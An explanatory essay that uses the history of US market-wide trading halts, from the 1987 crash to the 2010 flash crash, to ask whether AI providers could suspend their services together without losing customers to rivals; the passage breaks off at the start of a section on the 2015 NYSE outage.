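# Market-wide trading halts as a model for suspending AI services together

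## How a market-wide trading halt works, and what an AI suspension would be

A market-wide trading halt stops trading in all shares on all of a country's exchanges at once when a stock index falls steeply. Traders usually call it a market-wide circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the current in an overloaded circuit. The United States adopted its first such rules in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and other countries later wrote their own.

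Every exchange stops together in a market-wide halt, so none loses business to a rival by stopping. But if a company takes down a popular AI service because something has gone wrong, its competitors stay open and its customers can go to them. Whether AI services could also stop together depends on which features made market halts work or fail, and on whether AI services share them.

### Exchanges, indexes and futures

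A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. An exchange is an organisation that runs a marketplace for shares. It takes orders to buy and sell, matches them by price, and publishes the prices of the resulting trades. A US company normally lists its shares on one exchange, but other exchanges may trade them too, so a broker with shares to sell can choose where to send the order.

Traders can choose among many venues. SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), from the trade association of the US securities industry, lists 17 exchanges, over 30 alternative trading systems (private venues that match orders without being exchanges) and over 200 over-the-counter venues, where dealers trade directly with customers. The Texas Stock Exchange (2026) completed its phased opening in July 2026, after that count. In 2025, 50.6% of share volume traded off the exchanges,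 according to the *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* by Cboe, a company that runs several exchanges.

An index is a single number that tracks the prices of a group of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 of the largest US companies and gives the bigger ones more weight. A company called S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it throughout the trading day.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today. Futures on the S&P 500 trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and they let a trader bet on or insure against a fall in the whole index without trading any shares. Options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a set price, serve a similar purpose. All these markets move together. Someone who cannot sell shares can sell futures instead, and the falling futures price then pulls share prices down.

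### The US rule as it stands

The US halt has three triggers, each a fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* gives the terms in the table below. The second column adds an example to Nasdaq's terms, using a round number for the previous close. Times are in New York time.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level, if it closed at 5,000 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
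|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 4,350 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,000 | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. After a halt at 7%, the index can fall to 12% below its previous close, recover and fall again without triggering another halt. Because the thresholds reset each day, the rule responds to a sudden fall but not to a slow one of the same size. A market that lost 6% on each of three consecutive days would be down about 17%, and trading would never have been halted.

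The 3:25 cut-off is probably meant to leave time for trading to reopen before the regular close at 4:00. A halt that began at 3:25 could not end before 3:40. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) holds no reopening auctions after 3:50, according to its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), so a later halt would risk leaving shares frozen until the close.

The present levels date from 2012, after a sudden 9% drop on 6 May 2010 did not reach the older 10% trigger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, made them permanent in March 2022 with its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

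The halt covers every share and fund in the national market system, more than 9,000 of them in 2020. Options exchanges must stop when the share markets do, and the CME stops trading in its stock index futures. The halt is not set out in a single statute. Each exchange has it in its own rulebook, and so does FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, whose rules cover the half of the market that trades off-exchange. When the NYSE asked to make its version permanent, it expected the other exchanges and FINRA to file "substantively identical" proposals, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The SEC has to approve each proposal. An exchange therefore has no decision to make on the day. When the index crosses the threshold, the central systems that publish US share prices declare the halt and trading stops.

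Restarting trading takes more care than stopping it because orders have built up for fifteen minutes. The listing exchange for each share runs a reopening auction, which collects the waiting orders and calculates the price at which the most shares can trade. Nasdaq accepts orders for its own listed shares throughout the halt and publishes the imbalance between buyers and sellers, so that traders can see which side needs more orders and add them. It also sets price limits, called collars, 5% above and below the last price. If a share last traded at $100 and the auction price comes out at $93, below the $95 collar, Nasdaq extends the halt for that share by five minutes and moves the lower collar to $90. Fifteen minutes is therefore the minimum halt, and some shares resume trading later than others.

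Since October 2020, the CME has reopened its stock index futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before shares resume trading. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms recommended this so that share traders could see a fresh price before their own market reopened. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' later and fuller study of the halt rule, describes the change. After a Level 3 closure, the exchanges open as usual the next day, with no special procedure.

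Exchanges declare market-wide halts only during regular trading, which begins at 9:30 a.m. This left little trading uncovered when few people traded at night, but Nasdaq, the NYSE's Arca exchange and others scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The exchanges have proposed a different protection for those hours in the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). (LULD stands for "limit up-limit down", the rules that keep each share's price within a band and, by day, briefly pause trading in a share whose price stays at the edge.) At night, shares could not trade more than about 20% above or below their recent prices, with wider limits for low-priced shares and some funds. These limits would apply to each share separately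 and would not halt the whole market. The gap is small for now, because overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026.

### Why stop, and why everywhere

The first of a halt's two aims is to give people time. In a steep fall, sellers arrive faster than buyers, and those who might buy at a lower price cannot tell whether bad news or panic is causing the drop. Some of them need an hour to raise the cash. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's explanation for ordinary investors, ties the halts to declines that "may exhaust market liquidity", meaning the ready supply of people willing to take the other side of a trade. In its 2022 order, the SEC described a chance to "assess market conditions and systemic stress". When it reviewed the halts of March 2020, the SEC found the evidence inconclusive on whether the extra time calmed anyone, but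 saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

The other aim is to keep trading systems from being overloaded. Orders pass through matching systems, price feeds and back-office records, all of which have limited capacity. When orders exceed that capacity, as in October 1987, traders act on stale prices and do not know whether their trades have gone through. A halt gives the systems time to process the backlog. Exchanges have far more capacity today, and the recent rule documents are mostly about the first aim.

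Both aims fail if part of the market stays open. If only the NYSE stopped, brokers would send their sell orders to the other exchanges, where fewer buyers would be waiting, and prices would keep falling there. This movement of orders from a halted venue to an open one is called migration. The time to think would be of little use because prices would keep changing, and the load would shift to other exchanges' computers. The NYSE would also lose trading fees to its competitors, which is its competitive penalty. The halt also covers options and futures, because traders shut out of shares would turn to them next.

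### What suspending an AI service involves

When someone asks a chatbot a question, or a company's software sends a request to an AI model, computers in a data centre run the trained model and return the result. Running the model this way is called inference, and the earlier, separate process that produced the model is called training. A suspension temporarily stops all or part of a deployed AI service for its users.

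A provider can suspend an AI service fully or partly. It can end inference, so the model stops running and nobody gets an answer. It can keep the model running but refuse requests from certain accounts or countries, or withdraw one function such as web browsing. Or it can slow the service by capping each user's requests, as an exchange can slow trading without closing. The lighter measures spare harmless users, but they require the provider to know which users or functions are causing the trouble.

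A suspension can itself cause harm. During a trading halt, Nasdaq keeps unfilled orders on its book and customers may cancel them, so the status of each order is clear. AI services have no obvious equivalent. Many now act as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and an agent that loses its model halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. One switch also may not stop every copy of a model, because developers often sell the same model through several cloud companies as well as directly. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut it down at all, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

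A suspension differs from a pause, which stops or slows the training and development of models. A developer could suspend its chatbot this afternoon and go on training the successor overnight; it could equally pause all training while its users noticed nothing. The two also cost a company differently. A pause lets rivals pull ahead over months, whereas a suspension sends paying customers looking for an alternative within the hour. (The name "circuit breaker" also belongs to a technique for interrupting harmful outputs inside an AI model, which is unrelated to stopping a service.)

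An example with invented numbers shows the competitive penalty for stopping alone. Two AI providers, A and B, each sell $10 million of service a day. A fault turns up in both services, and each expects to pay $20 million in claims and repairs if it keeps running while engineers look for the cause. A one-day suspension would avoid that expense but cost the day's sales. If both stop, customers have nowhere else to go, so they wait and come back. If only one stops, 4% of its customers move to the other and stay for 100 days, costing it $40 million in sales (4% of $10 million a day for 100 days).

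| Invented example, in $ million | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep running | −20 | −20 |
| Both stop for a day | −10 | −10 |
| Only A stops | −50 | +20 |
| Only B stops | +20 | −50 |

If B keeps running, A loses 20 by running too and 50 by stopping. If B stops, A gains 20 by running (40 from B's customers, less 20 for the fault) and loses 10 by stopping. A does better by running in either case, and so does B. So both run, and each loses 20, twice what it would lose if both stopped. A rule that binds both removes the last two rows of the table, where only one stops, and each then loses less by stopping.

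The result depends on how many customers leave. If only 0.5% left, a lone halt would cost $15 million, less than the fault, and A would stop without waiting for anyone. The result also depends on customers waiting when both providers are down, which they might not do if they could switch to a third provider outside the rule or a good enough open-weight model. Finally, the example assumes that the company that caused the fault bears its whole cost. Where others bear part of the harm, a provider has even less reason to stop alone.

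### Five questions for every case

Five questions make one halt comparable with another, whether the thing that stops is a stock market or an AI service.

1. **What is measured?** A halt needs a trigger that everyone can see and nobody can argue with on the day. In 2020 the US task force considered replacing the S&P 500 with something people can actually trade, such as a futures contract or a fund that follows the index. It kept the index. The MWCB Working Group then asked for a second, independent calculation of it, in case the first should fail.
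2. **Who must stop?** The list has to include the substitutes as well as the direct competitors, which is why a fall in share prices also closes the options markets.
3. **How fast does the stop reach them?** A venue that gets the message a minute late has a minute in which to take everyone else's orders.
4. **What escapes it?** Some activity will lie outside any rule, as overnight share trading does. It matters how much there is, and whether it grows once the rest has stopped.
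5. **How does activity restart?** Share markets have the reopening auction. An AI service would come back to a backlog of requests and half-finished tasks, and someone would first have to decide that the fault was gone, a decision the fifteen-minute clock spares the exchanges.

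## October 1987 to October 1997: the first market-wide halts in the United States

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. It was the worst of four trading days in which the index fell 31% and US shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The exchanges had no rule for halting all share trading. President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, and gave it 60 days to investigate. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady Commission, reconstructed the crash from the exchanges' trading records, and its report led to the first rule for market-wide halts.

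### How shares and futures came apart

Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which fund managers sold more as prices fell, following a formula meant to limit their losses. They ran $60–90 billion this way, and mostly sold index futures, which was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. A typical formula required them to sell 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, and by the Friday before the crash prices had fallen about that far. By the Task Force's figures, the managers should already have sold at least $12 billion but had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming, and sold first.

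Price changes in futures normally spread to shares through index arbitrage. When futures trade below the value of the shares in the index, an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells the shares, which pushes the two prices back together. On the NYSE, arbitrageurs sent their share orders through DOT, an automated system for delivering orders to the trading floor. On 19 October investors entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT, and the mechanical printers on the floor fell behind. By about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs could no longer tell what price they would get for their shares, so they stopped selling shares and buying futures.

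Without those buyers, futures fell far below shares. Potential buyers of shares took the gap as a sign of further falls, and shares looked expensive compared with futures. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%, much more than the shares they were supposed to track.

Even the indexes were unreliable that morning. Many specialists, the NYSE dealers responsible for keeping an orderly market in particular shares, had so many sell orders that they did not open trading for up to an hour. The Dow and the S&P 500 still used Friday's closing prices for those shares, so both indexes were too high, and a halt triggered by either would have come late.

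Fear of an unplanned closure may have added to the selling. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, and the last 100 points of that drop came after reports spread that the NYSE might close.

On Tuesday parts of the market did close, one at a time. The Chicago Board Options Exchange stopped trading at 11:45 a.m. because too few of the shares behind its index options were trading. The CME suspended its index futures at 12:15 p.m., after many individual shares had stopped trading and in response to a rumour that the NYSE was about to close. The NYSE stayed open, and the Dow rose 125 points over the next 45 minutes. When futures reopened just after 1 p.m., the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. It recovered only after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

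This looks like the opposite of migration, since closing the futures market should have sent sellers into shares. According to the Task Force, many portfolio insurers had their clients' permission to sell futures but not shares, so they could not switch. Some buyers could, and with cheap futures unavailable they had a reason to buy shares instead. Forty-five minutes on a chaotic day is weak evidence, but it suggests that the effect of halting one market alone depends on which customers can go elsewhere.

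The greater danger that Tuesday was to credit. Traders who lose money on futures must pay the winners daily through a clearing house, which collects the payments and passes them on. Two investment banks waited until after 3 p.m. for about $1.5 billion they were owed, and false rumours spread that clearing houses and large firms had failed. Banks grew reluctant to lend. The Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with money, and the Task Force thought the outcome could have been far worse without that promise.

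### Hong Kong closes for the week

Hong Kong's stock exchange, by contrast, shut completely. On the morning of Tuesday 20 October, after prices fell about 11% on Monday, its governing committee suspended trading for the rest of the week. Trading in futures on the Hang Seng, the main local index, also stopped. Investors could not have predicted the closure from any rule, and shareholders who needed cash could not sell.

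The closure left the futures losses unsettled. Many investors who had bet on rising prices could not pay what they owed, and the company that guaranteed the contracts had far too little capital to cover them. The government and financial firms put together a HK$2 billion rescue loan over the weekend. When the exchange reopened on Monday 26 October, the Hang Seng fell by about a third in one day, and the authorities had to arrange more support for the futures market.

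Some of that fall would have happened without the closure, because Hong Kong share prices did not yet reflect a week of bad news. Tokyo's market, for example, lost nearly 15% on the Tuesday while Hong Kong's was shut. But the closure plainly failed to bring in buyers, and it stopped trading only in Hong Kong while investors elsewhere went on selling.

### The case for agreeing in advance

The Brady Commission's central finding was that shares, index futures and options "are in fact one market", although different exchanges ran them and different agencies supervised them. Portfolio insurers' selling of futures spread directly to shares, though the insurers had treated futures as a separate market with enough buyers for whatever they wanted to sell.

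The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms therefore recommended trading halts that would apply across all three markets. A halt would give firms time to settle their debts and check that their trading partners were solvent. It would also let exchanges publish the imbalance of orders to attract bargain hunters. If everyone knew about the halt beforehand, fund managers could not build strategies on the belief that they could sell billions of dollars of shares in an afternoon.

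The commission told opponents of trading halts that trading had halted in October anyway. Orders had jammed in DOT, exchanges had suspended trading without consulting one another, and some dealers had stopped answering their telephones. The commission argued that it was better to design a halt than to wait for the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It wanted one agency to coordinate the arrangement and thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified.

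The commission conceded that a halt could trap investors who wanted to get out and could disrupt hedging (trades made to offset a risk held elsewhere). In testimony that June, Gould (1988), a senior Treasury official, argued that markets had to be free to find new price levels and that narrow limits that caused frequent shutdowns would be "self-defeating". Several economists went further over the next few years. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) summarises their view that a closure at best postpones the trading that produces information about prices, and at worst drives people to sell before it begins.

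The commission's reply is strong for a crash like that of 1987, when the market was breaking down anyway, but it doesn't apply on a day when orders are going through normally. The argument over halts therefore depends heavily on where the trigger is set, which the commission left open.

### Why a halt might bring buyers back

Two economists on the Brady Commission's staff, Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, later worked out how a halt could help. Their paper *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991) starts from the delay between sending an order and learning its price. The delay hardly matters on an ordinary day, but on 19 October investors often paid or received a very different price from the one they had seen when they sent the order.

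Suppose a pension fund thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it trading at $40. The fund wants to buy, but its order has to wait in a queue, and the price it pays depends on how many other buyers and sellers arrive in the meantime. It might pay $30 or $55. The fund can set a maximum price, but then its order may reach the floor too late to be filled. So a cautious fund buys less than it would if it knew the price, or doesn't buy at all.

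The effect can be large. In the standard textbook model of a cautious investor, the size of an order is proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance of that gain, a measure of how uncertain it is. If a fund expects to gain $10 a share, and its estimate of the share's worth has a standard deviation (a typical error) of $10, the variance is 10², or 100. An independent uncertainty about the purchase price, with a standard deviation of $20, raises the variance to 10² + 20², or 500, and shrinks the fund's order to a fifth of its former size. These numbers are invented, but they show how uncertainty about the price can lead a fund to buy much less of a share that it believes is cheap.

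Every other bargain hunter faces the same problem, so few of them buy. The price then falls further and becomes harder to predict, which keeps still more of them away. Dealers can buy in their place only briefly. The NYSE's specialists began that Monday with at most $3 billion in buying power, and investors traded $21 billion of shares during the day.

A halt breaks the circle if it ends in a reopening auction, which shows buyers roughly what they will pay before anything trades. This removes most of the uncertainty about the purchase price, and in the example the fund's order returns to full size. On this account, the benefit comes more from the auction than from the passage of time, and a halt helps little when orders are already being filled promptly at the prices on the screen.

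### A trigger fixed in points

The exchanges adopted the first market-wide halt in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow would stop trading in shares, options and index futures for one hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. The Brady Commission had wanted a single agency to take charge, but instead the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved each exchange's version.

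| In force from | Fall in the Dow that stopped trading | Size as a percentage | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 / 400 points | 12% / 19% when adopted | 1 hour / 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 / 400 points | 4.5% / 7% in July 1996 | 30 minutes / 1 hour |
| Early 1997 | 350 / 550 points | 4.5% / 7.1% on 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes / 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10% / 20% / 30% | The same, reset each quarter | 1 hour / 2 hours / rest of the day, with changes in the afternoon |

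The thresholds for a halt stayed fixed in points while share prices rose. A fall of 250 points was 12% of a Dow at about 2,100, but only 4.5% of a Dow at about 5,500. A rule written for crashes could therefore halt trading after much smaller declines, though nobody had decided that it should.

Regulators had foreseen this problem. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brings together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, noted that in 1988 it had expected to review the triggers every quarter. Yet the first significant change came in July 1996, and it only shortened the halts. By that November a fall of 4.1% was enough to halt trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The SEC kept pressing the exchanges to agree on higher triggers, and early in 1997 they settled on 350 and 550 points.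 Part of the delay probably came from the need to coordinate. The rule was useful because the exchanges halted together, so none could sensibly change its trigger unless the others did too.

A related NYSE rule also became easier to trigger as the Dow rose. It restricted index arbitrage on any day when the Dow moved 50 points, which was about 2.5% when the exchange proposed the rule in 1988 but less than 1% by 1997. The restriction took effect nine times in 1993 and, by 1998, more than once a day on average.

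### 27 October 1997

The first market-wide halt came on Monday 27 October 1997, nine years after the rule was adopted. Currencies and share prices had been falling across East Asia for months, and Hong Kong's index dropped another 5.8% that day. US investors had begun to worry that this would hurt American companies' profits. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study based on trading records and interviews with the busiest firms, follows the day minute by minute.

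The Dow had closed on Friday at 7,715. By 1:59 p.m. on Monday it was down 344 points, six short of the 350-point trigger, but it recovered about 70 points in ten minutes. It turned down again and reached the trigger at 2:36 p.m., a fall of 4.5%. Trading in shares, options and index futures stopped for half an hour. When it resumed at 3:06 p.m., prices fell much faster than before. The Dow reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30 p.m. (Goldstein and Kavajecz put this at 3:36). The second halt was to last an hour and only half an hour of the session remained, so the market closed for the day. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2%.

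On Tuesday the Dow fell another 188 points by 10:06 a.m. but closed up 337 points, or 4.7%. More than a billion shares traded on each of the NYSE and Nasdaq. Prices were still falling half an hour into the new session, so the rebound does not show that the halts had calmed investors. The SEC staff attributed the recovery to buyers who thought shares had become cheap.

The SEC staff called the first halt "benign but of little utility", and almost nobody they interviewed had needed it. The Dow had fallen as far in a day on 11 occasions since 1945, orders were going through, and no firm reported panic selling or a shortage of cash. Most trading desks waited. The NYSE published price indications for only a few stocks during the half-hour halt, because most had no large imbalance of orders, and more than 82% of its S&P 500 stocks were trading again within four minutes of the restart.

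They also looked for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help cause it. S&P 500 shares fell by about 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the two halts. The first trigger seems to have had little magnet effect. Prices had come within a few points of it and rebounded, and NYSE volume did not jump just before the halt at 2:36.

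The evidence is stronger for the second. Nearly every firm told the staff that, once trading resumed, the 550-point trigger pulled the market down. Traders knew that reaching it would end the session, and some had positions they needed to adjust before the close. Some appear to have switched from shares to futures, where they could trade faster, and share prices then followed futures down. The gap between buying and selling prices widened to about one and a half times its size on a calmer day the week before. However, the steepest one-minute falls came several minutes before the trigger, and a falling market can speed up even when no one expects a halt. The staff concluded that they could not settle the question from one afternoon of trading.

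In a study published in a journal in 2004, Goldstein and Kavajecz rebuilt the list of waiting limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price or better, for 100 NYSE stocks at roughly half-hour intervals. They compared the days around the halt with similar days in July and September. As the first halt approached, orders to sell at once became larger and more numerous, and investors cancelled more of their limit orders to buy. This fits a magnet effect, but as the two economists point out, it also fits any steep fall in prices.

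Their findings for the halt itself fit poorly with Greenwald and Stein's theory. Investors cancelled more limit orders than they placed during the half hour, so fewer orders were waiting when trading resumed. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because most of the cancelled orders were at prices well away from the market. The larger withdrawal came on Tuesday, when many investors did not replace orders that had expired overnight, and specialists and floor brokers kept trading going in their place. The halt was also a poor test of the theory, because Greenwald and Stein had described a market in which buyers could not tell what price they would pay, whereas buyers mostly could at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October.

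### From points to percentages

The early close drew more complaints than the half-hour halt. Firms use closing prices to value their holdings and to settle options, and one told the SEC staff that it had lost more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position. If the market had shut early on a day when many options expired, the losses could have been severe. In testimony the following year, the SEC said that "markets operate best when they are open" and that halts were for very rare occasions.

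In April 1998 the SEC and the CFTC approved triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. At the start of each quarter the NYSE would convert these into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month, so the triggers would follow the market without a new agreement among the exchanges. A 12% trigger, the level chosen in 1988, would have been about 926 points on 27 October 1997, far more than the 554 points the Dow fell that day.

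The new rule also made an early close less likely. A 10% fall would stop trading for an hour before 2 p.m., for half an hour between 2 and 2:30, and not at all after that. A 20% fall would end the session only if it came at 2 p.m. or later, while a 30% fall would end it at any time.

One mismatch between the markets remained. The CME would not let its S&P 500 futures fall more than 20% in a day, but before 2 p.m. shares could keep trading until they had lost 30%. The regulators asked the CME to reconsider part of this arrangement but judged the two sets of rules close enough. No fall tested them before the SEC approved lower triggers in 2012.

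## 6 May 2010: one exchange slowed and trading moved to others

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered most of that loss within the next ten. The flash crash, as it became known, did not trigger the market-wide halt adopted in 1998, but two exchanges' own safeguards took effect. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares while other venues continued trading, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in its main stock index future for five seconds.

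Share trading had spread across more venues since 1987. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, counted between 50 and 70 of them at a hearing two weeks after the crash, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Each had its own way of pausing trading, or none.

### From a large sale to trades at a penny

According to the SEC's timeline, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow down 1.5% by 2 p.m. By 2:42 it was down 3.9%. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, reaching 9,872 at 2:47, 9.2% below the previous day's close. Nine minutes later it had regained about 600 points, and it ended the day down 3.2%.

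The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, investigated together. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks and a fuller final report that September. The final report begins with a fund manager that started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32. The E-mini is the CME's most heavily traded future on the S&P 500. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was a little above 1,100, so the order was worth about $4.1 billion.

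The manager used a computer program that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next was 900. On a quieter day such an order might have taken hours. That afternoon trading was about ten times heavier than normal, so the program finished in roughly 20 minutes.

Trading volume was a poor guide to the number of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the program sold faster in response.

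The importance of the one sale is still disputed. Terrence Duffy, the CME's executive chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that the E-mini was a leading indicator of the fall in shares but did not cause it. US prosecutors later blamed part of the selling pressure on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large E-mini orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

The fall spread from futures to shares much as it had in 1987, through traders who buy in one market and sell in the other. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, people had to work out whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to resume trading. Some firms cut back their trading and others left the market.

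In some securities, only stub quotes remained. Some exchanges required market makers, the firms that offer both to buy and to sell, to post two prices at all times, but did not require sensible ones. A firm that did not want to trade could post stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent and to sell at $100,000. Once all other bids were gone, an order to sell at the best available price was filled at one cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly lost more than 99% of their price, and Apple was among five securities that traded at $100,000. Procter & Gamble, one of the 30 companies in the Dow, fell 36% in three and a half minutes and soon recovered to about $60.

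That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price more than 60% away from the last price before 2:40. Nearly 21,000 trades qualified. Sales of Procter & Gamble at $37, about 39% below its earlier price, still stood. Schapiro said the 60% threshold felt "quite arbitrary". She also pointed out that cancellations discourage people from buying at very low prices, when a falling market most needs buyers, because they may lose the trade afterwards.

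### The New York slowdown

The NYSE set limits, called liquidity replenishment points, on how far a share's price could move in a short time. When a share reached its limit, the exchange stopped automatic matching of orders for it and in effect held a brief auction, so that floor dealers and other traders could add orders. The exchange continued to accept orders and display its prices. This happened 100 to 200 times on a typical day, and each pause lasted seconds at most.

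Under federal rules, the slowdown acted as a halt on one exchange alone. Regulation NMS, the SEC's main set of rules on trading between exchanges, normally bars a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. That protection covers only prices at which an order can trade immediately, so when the NYSE went slow in a share, other venues could ignore its price.

Suppose the best bid for a share is $40 on the NYSE, and the next best is $35 on Nasdaq. Ordinarily a broker's order to sell gets $40. If the NYSE is in slow mode, the order can trade on Nasdaq at $35, and the next order may get only $20 there. The $40 bid still exists, but computers programmed to trade instantly skip it. On 6 May, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, an all-electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE, stopped sending orders in the slowed shares to the NYSE.

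Eric Noll, a Nasdaq executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that the NYSE's slowdown had signalled trouble and sent orders elsewhere at a critical moment. Nasdaq had cancelled trades in 236 securities, over 90% of them listed on the NYSE or its sister exchanges, Arca and Amex. The NYSE had slowed trading in all 42 of those securities listed on its main market.

Larry Leibowitz, the chief operating officer of the NYSE's parent company, defended the slowdown at the same hearing. He said the exchange had cancelled no trades, though it handled more orders than any other. Its share of trading between 2:40 and 3:00 was five percentage points higher than usual for that time of day, and 85% of the cancelled trades were in securities listed elsewhere.

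The two sets of figures can be reconciled because Noll counted all three of the group's exchanges and Leibowitz counted only the main one. Subtracting the NYSE's 42 securities and Nasdaq's own 20 from the 236 leaves about 170. Most of these were probably exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Arca listed nearly all such funds and did not use the slowdown, so most of the securities with absurd prices were never in slow mode.

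The 42 shares that went slow are weaker evidence than Noll suggested, because a steep fall triggered the slowdown. They would have gone slow whether or not the rule did any harm. Leibowitz's market-share figure covers all shares over 20 minutes, so it might not show orders leaving the worst-hit shares for a minute or two.

The slowdown may still have hurt the funds indirectly. Traders need to know what a fund's shares are worth to keep its price in line with them, and Leibowitz himself said that traders could not tell whether Procter & Gamble was at $39 or $56. The funds also became harder to trade because three other exchanges, including Nasdaq, stopped sending orders to Arca, which left it open but partly cut off from the rest of the market. They did this under a rule that lets a venue bypass another that seems to be responding too slowly. Arca's managers said its systems were working and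 that they never learned why Nasdaq had done it.

In May the regulators' staffs left open whether differences between the exchanges' rules had worsened the shortage of buyers. Their final report gave most weight to the withdrawal of the firms that normally bought, and did not treat the New York slowdown as a main cause. That seems a fair reading. The slowdown appears to have protected orders that stayed on the NYSE and probably did some harm to orders that traded elsewhere, though nobody has shown how much.

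The two exchanges agreed that circuit breakers should apply across venues. Leibowitz said the NYSE's mechanism was fully effective only if other venues observed it, and Noll said, "We don't believe markets should compete on circuit breakers." The NYSE phased out its mechanism in 2013 as limit up-limit down, the price bands that apply on every exchange, took effect, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2013). WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reports that the NYSE thought the mechanism had been useful and objected to losing it.

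### Five seconds in Chicago

The CME's safeguard interrupted chains of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell when the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order, and so on. If the chain would move the E-mini's price beyond a set range, the CME's system pauses trading in the contract for a few seconds, though traders can still send orders. The range that day was about six index points, or half a percent.

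The pause came at 2:45:28, after the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Trading resumed five seconds later, and the price steadied and began to rise. Gary Gensler, the chairman of the CFTC, told the senators that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 began to rise seven seconds after the E-mini did, and that individual shares followed between 15 seconds and two minutes later.

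A seller in New York could turn to dozens of other venues, but the CME in Chicago had nearly the whole market in S&P 500 futures. Its decision to pause trading therefore stopped nearly everyone who traded them, and the CME gave up no business by making it. Noll described the pause as effectively a market-wide halt in futures. However, shares and index funds, which were substitutes for the futures, went on trading, and some shares were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

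The timing suggests that the pause may have ended the crash. The fund manager's continued selling supports this view. Its program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were rising, so prices cannot have turned because the program ran out of contracts to sell; buyers had returned. Greenwald and Stein's theory also recommends a pause that collects orders before trading resumes, and the staffs' final report cited this pause as an example of a halt that worked.

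But this was only one pause, and a fall of 5% in a few minutes on no new information would have attracted buyers sooner or later. Some may already have been preparing to buy. Five seconds is also too short for a person to telephone a client or raise cash. If the pause helped, it did so by letting computers' buy orders build up, which is a narrower benefit than the Brady Commission had in mind when it proposed giving people time to think.

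### Do orders move when one exchange stops?

On 6 May 2010, so much went wrong at once that the effect of a single stop is hard to isolate. A simpler case came on 8 July 2015, when a technical fault led the NYSE to suspend all trading on its exchange from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. while every other venue stayed open.

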